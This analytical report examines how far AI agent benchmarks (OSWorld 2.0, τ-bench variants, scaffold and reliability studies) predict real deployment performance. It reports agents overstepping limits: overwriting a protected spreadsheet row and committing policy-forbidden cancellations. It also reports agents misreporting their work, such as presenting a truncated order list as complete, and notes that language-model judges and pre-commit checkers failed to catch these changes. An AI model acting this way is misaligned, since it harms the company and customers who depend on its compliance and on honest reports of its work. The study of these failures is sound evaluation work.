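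Cristescu and colleagues attribute the steep fall to basic flaws in how agents manage memory and plan, but judging by the predictions, the ordinary accumulation of errors could explain most of it. Four of the five agents did somewhat better on complex tasks than the formula predicts. The strongest agent did worse than predicted, and so did people, who had to learn unfamiliar applications and type some answers in a strict data format. Trained employees would probably score much higher than 61.2%.

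The benchmark's developers work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and UiPath's own agent took the top two places. A competitor might have chosen other tasks. The models tested are more than a year old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current products perform.

Claude's success rate on simple tasks fell from 89.0% on a 1024×768 screen to 37.5% on a 4K screen, where it more often misjudged the position of buttons. A company running an agent on a virtual machine can choose the screen resolution, and should use the same one as the vendor's tests.

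### Where long workflows go wrong

Yuan and colleagues examined the OSWorld 2.0 runs and found that agents failed more often because they lost constraints from the instructions, such as a required file format, than because they could not click or write code, which was seldom the problem. They also overlooked information that arrived during the task. In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message overrides a rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 missed an approval, and GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

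Agents did worst on tasks that depended on hidden state, meaning information that the instruction does not give and the agent has to find and keep up to date. When information was missing altogether, as in a visa application without evidence of funds, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user. Agents also skipped final checks or left errors they had noticed. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

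During a reconciliation, an agent might forget which exchange rate to use, miss a corrected invoice that arrives halfway through, or overlook a credit note filed under another booking. OSWorld 2.0 tests some of these situations much more than others. Hidden state matters in 43 of its 108 workflows, but only ten workflows change while the agent is working and only six require it to consult the user. An agent could fail all ten that change and still score 90%.

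Agents often fail to check results in shorter tasks too. Of the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues identified, 39% came from poor checking or ignoring what was on the screen, 35% from poor planning and 14% from faulty actions such as clicking the wrong button. One agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 fell as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But the time a person needs only partly predicts how hard a workflow is for an agent. Of the workflows that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy, although those percentages could come from as few as nine workflows. For example, one hotel-booking page has a promotional pop-up that keeps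 moving. A person closes it without much thought, but an agent locates the close button from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

### When users set the tasks

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users supply the tasks. Each user set up a Windows or Linux desktop and wrote a request. Two anonymous agents attempted it on identical machines, and the user watched the recordings, chose the better agent and marked each result as correct or not. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 2025 and earlier. Most of the 1,058 users were paid participants.

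The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks. It compares how five agents ranked on the Arena and on OSWorld. The first and last agents were the same on both, while the Arena's second, third and fourth ranked third, fourth and second on OSWorld. The rank correlation is 0.7, which would be fairly encouraging if it came from more than five agents.

The results for CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, are stronger evidence of a mismatch. It scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, where Yutori's list gives Claude Sonnet 4 at most 43.9%. In the Arena, users marked 41.8% of CoAct-1's results as correct, against 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so chance could explain much of its 10-point deficit, but is unlikely to explain why it lost a 16-point lead. It was competitive on technical tasks such as debugging, but on everyday requests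 it often used code where clicking would have worked better. This fits Epoch AI's finding that much of the work in OSWorld can be done with scripts.

Users mostly preferred the agent that got the task right. They also tended to favour agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. When both agents succeeded, speed had no consistent effect on users' preferences. But users sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making sensible progress, which is reasonable for someone who is watching and can take over. If the travel company runs its reconciliations overnight, the Arena's correctness rates are more relevant than its preference rankings, because nobody will be there to take over.

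## Customer-service benchmarks: simulated customers and automatic grading

Bookings and refunds make up 60% of the travel company's tasks, and τ-bench and its successors are the closest public tests of that work. The best current systems complete more than 80% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In these tests, a language model plays the customer, and a program grades the result by comparing databases at the end. In 2026, researchers replaced the simulated customer with people and had other people check the program's grades.

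In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The conversation took three turns when GPT-4o played the customer and eight when a person did. GPT-4o opened with a greeting and the reason for the return. When the agent asked for identification, GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order, and GPT-4o confirmed the item, the order number and a refund through PayPal in a single message. The person typed only the name and ZIP code, the lookup failed, and the agent asked again. The person then tried a username, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was.

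### Later versions of τ-bench

Sierra, the company whose researchers built τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. τ²-bench added the telecom tasks, in which the simulated user has tools too. For example, the agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the user can turn off airplane mode on the phone.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a program builds each telecom task from small parts. One part breaks the phone, another lists the actions that repair it, and a third checks the result. Combining 15 groups of faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that each task is solved once the agent and customer have done all the listed actions, and not before.

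This design makes the simulated customer more reliable, because it reads the phone's state from a tool instead of making it up. The customer's error rate was 16% in telecom, compared with 40% in retail, and its rate of serious errors was 6%, compared with 12%. Barres and colleagues also tested agents that operated the phone themselves. Success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the agents had to guide a customer instead. Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of the telecom tasks.

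τ³-bench added a bank. An airline agent receives the whole policy at the start, but the banking agent has to search 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 of them, according to Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, and the documents also contain the only mention of 51 of the tools. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. The simulated customer follows set rules at critical moments. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

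GPT-5.2 had the best result at release, 25.5% on the 97 banking tasks. Even when the agent received the necessary documents, the best result was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which had to search for the documents itself. If the travel company's fare rules are scattered over dozens of suppliers' documents, the banking score is more relevant than the airline score.

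*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) added speech by moving the airline, retail and telecom tasks to live calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. Voice agents often misheard one letter of a name or email address, could not identify the customer, and failed every later step. Voice products have probably improved since March 2026, but a company that answers customers by phone should still ask for a voice score.

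Other tests of customer support are much harder than τ-bench's original tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the support desk of a computer-parts shop and grades agents on criteria written by experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every criterion on 30.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so on 29.7%. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. The search tool returned its maximum of ten orders, which went back only to 18 November, and the model reported them as the complete list. Training another model on this simulated shop raised its score on τ²-bench's retail tasks by 7.4 points, so the two tests seem to require some of the same skills despite their very different success rates.

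### Faults that survived the repairs

τ³-bench also corrected many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, using fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others. In October 2026, *J-tau* still put the share of invalid airline and retail tasks at about 10%. In some, the customer's instructions do not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess which one the answer key contains. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of attempts at six faulty airline tasks in English, and 77.8% after their repair and translation.

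The project also found a flaw in how the benchmark averages its scores. The software treats an empty reply as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and leaves the attempt out of the average if the fault persists. The very small model Qwen3.5-4B often sent empty replies. Its airline score was 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared and 8 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers counted its empty replies as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction hardly changed the strong models' scores, so it matters most to a buyer considering a small, cheap model.

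### The same agent with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They gave 451 adults in the United States the simulator's instructions. Three people attempted each of the 165 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and the grader stayed the same.

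The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. That was the most extreme result of 31, so luck probably raised it a little, but chance alone would rarely produce a 14-point gap over so many conversations.

Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or sound human, and the agent scored lower with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that produces lower scores is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

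The general-purpose models were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. GPT-4o, a common choice for the role, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

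People were also blunter than the simulator when something went wrong. When the agent pulled up the wrong reservation in one airline task, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulator apologised and suggested which booking to start with.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". This could plausibly explain the higher success rates, but they did not change the simulators' behaviors one at a time to see which ones matter. In a small trial, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people.

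A simulator can also behave unlike people and still give roughly the right success rates. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. Rates with GPT-4o as the simulated customer differed from rates with people by 9.6 points on average, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between two sets of people. For a company that wants a forecast, this comparison is more useful than a count of polite phrases.

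### Hard tasks and different speakers

A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that simulators could make an agent look worse as well as better. The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed all five times to tasks it had always completed. Each participant attempted four of them.

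The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with Americans only 39.0% of the time.

Part of the result on the hardest tasks comes from the way the researchers chose them. When the simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with real people can only be the same or higher, so the simulator can only look accurate or too pessimistic. Five failures in a row can also be bad luck. If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, an agent that had failed a task five times would succeed on about 14% of later attempts. Selection might therefore explain about half of the 30.8%. The rest could come from mistakes the simulated customer makes on some tasks. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by selection, although it is based on only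 three tasks.

The two studies agree more closely on average success rates. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks from success levels between 0% and 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50% by design. The average with Americans was 45.2%. In both studies, agents tended to score higher with simulated customers than with people, by about 5 points in one and by as much as 14 in the other. The studies used different agents, tasks and simulators, so a buyer cannot correct a vendor's score by subtracting either figure.

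Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the speaker. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Differences between participants from the three other countries and the American groups of the same age were small enough to be due to chance. Two travel companies can have success rates several points apart simply because different people write to them.

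An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers use different simulators. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of model training, used Claude Opus 4.6 for τ²-bench, while *J-tau* uses GLM-5.2. Two published scores a few points apart may therefore differ only because different models played the customer.

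Participants in both human studies role-played customers, which probably lowered the agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues found that the user alone was at fault in 28 of the 45 failed conversations they examined with people, compared with 18 of 45 with simulators. A participant can misread a task sheet and ask to return the wrong item, but someone with a faulty air purifier at home knows which item it is. However, real customers may be angrier than paid participants and may leave before the agent has finished. The faulty tasks in τ-bench make the absolute success rates even less certain.

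Each study also had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether agents would rank differently with real customers than with simulated ones. For example, an agent that relies on customers to volunteer their details could see its score fall much more with real customers than one that asks good questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

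### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study reported whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had marked as failures. Of those it had marked as passes, they called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves about 67% successful. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success whether the grader had passed or failed the conversation. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again also hardly differed between the two groups.

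Some of this disagreement comes from conversations in which the agent correctly refused the customer's request because company policy did not allow it. One answer on the survey was that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained, and the grader had passed 81% of the conversations with that answer.

The reverse case is more worrying for a company. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket, and the agent does so even though the fare rules forbid it. The customer is pleased, but the grader finds the cancelled reservation and fails the agent. That is the right grade, because the customer hasn't read the policy or seen the records, and one forbidden refund may cost the company more than several clumsy conversations.

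An automatic grader can score agents correctly only if its answer key is correct. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The faults in the other 24 include answer keys that have the wrong passenger details and answer keys that require cancellations the policy forbids. An agent that follows the policy fails the tasks that require forbidden cancellations.

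When a policy has been broken, the company should trust someone who has checked the policy and the records over a satisfied customer. Customers are still the better judges of whether the agent asked too many questions and whether they would use it again. A database comparison measures neither, so the travel company needs both the comparison and customers' ratings, and should keep them separate.

### Four ways to grade the same conversation

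Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, producing 2,160 conversations. Four automatic methods graded every conversation. Two people then graded 120 of the conversations by checking the policy, the full conversation and every change to the records. They did not see the automatic verdicts or the answer key.

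The first of the four methods was the benchmark's own grader. The second was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, that judged from the conversation whether the agent had succeeded. Companies often use such a judge in live service, where no answer key exists. The third used the same judge but also gave it the policy. The fourth was a simple rule that checked only whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent had made one.

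| Method | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader | 81.8% | 0 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 |
| Language-model judge with the policy | 62.2% | 11 |
| Language-model judge | 58.4% | 11 |

In the 11 conversations counted in the last column, the agent committed a change that the policy did not allow, such as the forbidden cancellation. Im calls this a premature commitment. The judge passed all 11. When it graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of those that the grader had failed.

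The measured success rate depends heavily on the grading method. The agents succeeded in about 96% of the 2,160 conversations according to the judge, but in 53% according to the benchmark's grader. The people's verdicts, weighted to represent all the conversations, imply about 57%. The grader wrongly passed some conversations and wrongly failed others, so its errors partly cancelled out, while nearly all the judge's errors were undeserved passes. If a vendor reports that its agent resolves 90% of requests, the travel company should ask who or what judged them resolved.

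A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did somewhat better. Its grades matched people's 73.7% of the time, and it passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its instructions, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. Staff at a company using it this way would have to recheck a lot of good work.

The simple rule has a perfect record on forbidden changes because Im counted only changes that the answer key did not call for, and the rule flags all of these by definition. The rule cannot check whether an expected change had the right content. People found 29 more conversations in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the records and the rule missed it. In 25 of them, the agent had made an expected change incorrectly or at the wrong time. The rule still costs little to run, and a company can use it wherever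 it knows in advance whether a request should lead to a change.

Without added safeguards, the study's agents, which ran on GPT-4.1 models, made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. More of the airline tasks require a refusal, which probably explains much of the difference. A travel company with strict fare rules would probably see a rate closer to the airline figure, though current agents may do better.

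The study also tested safeguards that checked the agent's proposed changes before they took effect. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In retail they tended to block legitimate requests, and Im traced two such cases to missing evidence. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's "pending" status came at character 950, so the checker kept rejecting a valid change.

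The human grades also have limits. The two graders were Im and a colleague at the same organisation. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 74% of conversations, even after discussing the criteria and grading again. None of the four automatic methods judged compliance better than calling every conversation compliant would have. If two careful people with the policy in front of them disagree on about a quarter of conversations, a company with vague refund rules will struggle to grade any agent until it clarifies them.

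### Consistency over repeated attempts

Customer-service benchmarks often report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, then

pass^k = average over tasks of (pₜ)ᵏ

Testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the task contributes C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. A task with seven successes in eight attempts contributes 35/70, or 0.5, to pass^4 and 0 to pass^8.

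The same average success rate can go with very different values:

| How an 80% success rate comes about | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 41% | 17% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 56% | 51% |
| Four tasks in five always succeed, the fifth never does | 80% | 80% |

Pass^8 measures repeated attempts at the same task, but the travel company's next eight customers will bring different tasks. If their requests are drawn at random from the tasks in the table, the chance that all eight are served correctly is 0.8⁸, or 17%, in every row, even where pass^8 is 80%.

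Pass^k adds information about how failures are distributed across requests. In the last row, the company could find out which requests always fail, such as group bookings with several fare types, and send them to staff. The agent could then handle the rest with little checking. In the first row, any request might fail, so the company would have to check them all.

Real results lie between these extremes. On the banking tasks, Sierra reports a pass^4 of 20.6% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 37.4% of single attempts. If the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o's pass^4 on the retail tasks was also far higher than it would have been under that assumption.

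Agents with similar success rates can also differ in consistency. On Princeton's cleaned airline tasks, the leading agent succeeded on 83.1% of attempts and had an outcome-consistency score of 0.77 out of 1, while another succeeded on 78.5% but scored only 0.50. Consistency is of little use by itself, since an agent that succeeded on 32.1% of attempts scored 0.69, largely by failing the same tasks repeatedly.

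Faulty tasks distort pass^k more than they distort the average. If the answer key requires one of two payment cards and the instructions don't say which, even a perfect agent has to guess. It will pass half the time, but it has only a 1 in 256 chance of passing eight times in a row.

The simulated customer also affects pass^k. The same model usually plays the same customer in every attempt, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulators vary less in style than people do. An agent's pass^8 with a simulator may therefore overstate how consistently it would treat eight people with the same problem. The travel company could check this by having several employees ask the agent for the same refund, each in their own words.

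## Whether a ranking holds for other scaffolds and benchmarks

A benchmark score measures one model in one scaffold, and the travel company may well deploy a different combination. The vendor may sell its own scaffold, or the company may replace the model a few months after buying. The company may also have to rely on a benchmark that tests other kinds of work. In each case, it needs to know how much of a system's lead on the benchmark would carry over to its own deployment.

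### The same models in other scaffolds

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks of command-line and professional work. They also ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, the companies' own scaffolds. The table shows how many of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks each of two models completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
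|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| The model developer's own | 31 | 35 |

Claude led GPT-6 Astra by five tasks in OpenHands but trailed it by 19 in PI, so a buyer who saw only one of these results would pick whichever model led there. Each model attempted each task once, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but the gap in PI almost certainly isn't. The scaffold clearly affected the size of the gap between the models, but these results don't establish that Claude is the better model in any scaffold.

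The developer's own scaffold was not always the best choice either. Claude did best in Claude Code on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, and GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. Some of the differences came from small design choices. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks stalled on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit command.

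In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) are more sceptical about the effect of scaffolds. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified's bug-fixing tasks, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same system. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, and led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

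The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Developers have had years to refine how their scaffolds fix bugs, while a Terminal-Bench 4 task can run for up to eight hours and gives a scaffold many more chances to mishandle a failure. Li and colleagues also had no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance, so some of the differences they found are probably noise.

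*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six of the seven scaffolds, but five different models came second in those six. Many of the models were within a point or two of each other. This suggests that a clear leader will keep its place in most scaffolds, but close rivals are likely to change places.

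### Ranking models or ranking systems

If the travel company buys a finished agent, it needs a ranking of systems. That ranking should reflect how well the model works with the vendor's scaffold, because a good fit makes the product better. If the company's own engineers build the scaffold and it pays only for access to a model, it needs a ranking of models that will hold in a scaffold nobody has tested yet. A model's good fit with the benchmark's scaffold would then make the ranking misleading.

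A benchmark score can be a poor measure of the model when the scaffold handles most of the task. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads pages of trade records, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that two leading models both scored 97.5 with this scaffold, and a script without a language model scored 96.8. When they left retries, duplicates and submission to the model and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

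A company that deployed the original scaffold could have chosen the cheapest model, because all seven models compared in it submitted identical records. A company building its own scaffold would have needed the second set of scores. The same study found that switching between τ-bench's four built-in scaffolds could change one model's success rate by up to 27 percentage points. Each combination was tested on 15 retail tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks, and much of it may be due to chance.

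A buyer of a finished product also has to account for updates. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds get more than two new releases a day. In one case, 35 successive releases of a scaffold did not significantly increase success but nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed. Updates can therefore raise the cost of a tested system without improving its performance.

### Generalizability theory

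Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a way to measure how far a ranking depends on the conditions of a test. Suppose several teachers mark pupils' essays on several topics. The marks vary because some pupils write better, but also because some topics are harder, some teachers are stricter, and some teachers like a particular pupil's style. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much each factor contributes, and then predict how dependable the ranking would be with more topics or more teachers.

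Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent leaderboards. Models replace the pupils, tasks replace the topics and scaffolds replace the teachers. Because each result is a pass or a fail, they work with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of passing. For a single benchmark, they treat the log-odds as a sum:

log-odds = average + model + task + scaffold + (model × task) + (model × scaffold) + (task × scaffold)

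The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, the model × scaffold term is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than you would expect from how good each is overall.

If all the models faced the same tasks in the same scaffolds, a hard task or a clumsy scaffold doesn't affect their ranking. The terms that can change it appear in the formula for reliability:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

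Here M is the variance between models, MT is the variance of the model × task interaction, MS is the variance of the model × scaffold interaction, and R is the residual, which covers luck and anything specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula has the same form as V/(V + N), the expected correlation between two short tests, but splits the noise N by source. A reliability of 0.68 means that if someone repeated the whole test with new tasks and new scaffolds of the same kinds, the two sets of model scores should correlate at about 0.68.

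Suppose M is 1, MT is 2, MS is 0.8 and R is 3.29. (The log-odds scale fixes the last of these at π²/3.) With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 2/50 + 0.8/2 + 3.29/100) = 1/1.473 = 0.68

With unlimited tasks, the terms divided by t disappear, but the reliability rises only to 1/1.4, or 0.71, because adding tasks can't reduce the noise from scaffolds, which made up about 85% of the original noise. With 50 tasks and four scaffolds, the reliability is 1/1.256, or 0.80.

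An evaluation can add scaffolds without adding runs by using fewer tasks. Running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds takes 100 runs per model, the same as 50 tasks in each of two, but the reliability is 0.76 instead of 0.68.

For a ranking of systems, the differences between scaffolds and the fit between model and scaffold count as real differences, not noise. If the scaffolds themselves have a variance of 0.5 and the task × scaffold interaction a variance of 1, then 50 tasks give

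(1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + (2 + 1 + 3.29)/50) = 0.95

So the same benchmark can be very reliable for a company that buys finished products and mediocre for one that buys only models.

### Reliability on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues' main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton run. The data cover 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each, and only nine models ran on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each variance, and the range is wide when there is little data.

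| Benchmark | Kind of work | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Bug fixing | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
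| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Rankings of systems were reliable on every benchmark, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks would increase the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, with the largest increase on τ-bench Airline.

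Judging by the published variances, the reliability figures for models are for tests in a single scaffold. With unlimited tasks, adding a second scaffold would raise reliability from 0.67 to about 0.80 on τ-bench Airline and from 0.15 to about 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models if both used the same tasks. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.15, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58) and rests on 13 models and two scaffolds, Browser Use and SeeAct. The models were also close in underlying ability, which would make them hard to rank with any test. The low estimate is a good reason not to choose a model from one scaffold's Online-Mind2Web results, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is a poor test of systems.

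Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent completed. The researchers estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help or hinder. Two scaffolds with the same overall score may therefore fail on different bookings, which matters to a company that has already decided which requests to send to its staff.

The high reliability for systems means only that they would rank in much the same order on new tasks built in the same way, with the same grader and the same simulated customer. It describes the whole leaderboard, not a shortlist. SciCode's high reliability for models depends partly on the log-odds scale, since every model completed fewer than a tenth of the tasks. The success rates themselves were less reliable than the order on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several.

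### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues then asked how reliably a test could rank models across many kinds of work. They estimated a reliability of about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine benchmarks.

Using more benchmarks helps because it averages out differences in how well each model suits a particular benchmark. In their estimates, differences between models that persist across benchmarks and scaffolds have a variance of about 0.61. Models also do relatively better on some benchmarks than others, sometimes only in a particular scaffold, and this adds a variance of about 0.57. Averaging over nine benchmarks reduces that to about 0.06. The general fit between models and scaffolds adds about 0.13 with one benchmark or nine, so with nine it is the largest source of error.

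Broad testing can also be cheap. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would have cost $8,144 and given a reliability of roughly 0.71. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since CORE-Bench Hard separated the models best and leaving it out increased the uncertainty more than leaving out any other benchmark.

To check whether their adjusted ranking was useful beyond the nine benchmarks, the researchers compared it with models' results on four others. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The adjusted ranking had an average tau of 0.79, while a plain average of each model's scores had 0.46. This means the adjusted ranking put about 89% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 73% for the plain average.

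The check was small. SWE-bench Verified shared 20 models with the leaderboard, and the other three benchmarks shared six or seven each. On τ²-bench, the adjusted ranking had a tau of 0.87 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.98), and the plain average had a tau of 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85). The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but the improvement was not statistically clear on any of them. The check compared the rankings only with other benchmarks, so it did not directly test how well they predict performance at work.

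Much of the improvement may come from filling gaps in the data. A plain average makes a model look worse if it was run mostly on hard benchmarks or in poor scaffolds, and the adjustment corrects for this. A buyer who sees an average on a public leaderboard should therefore check whether all the models were run on the same benchmarks.

### A shared ability or specific strengths

The gain from combining benchmarks suggests that some models are better at most tasks. If so, a broad index would predict performance well even on work that no benchmark covers. But models may also have particular strengths, in which case the travel company should prefer the benchmark closest to its own work, even if it is small.

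The main evidence for a shared ability comes from large collections of scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale and assumes that a single ability underlies most of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension fits the data very well. The pattern that remains after removing that dimension is associated with Anthropic's Claude models.

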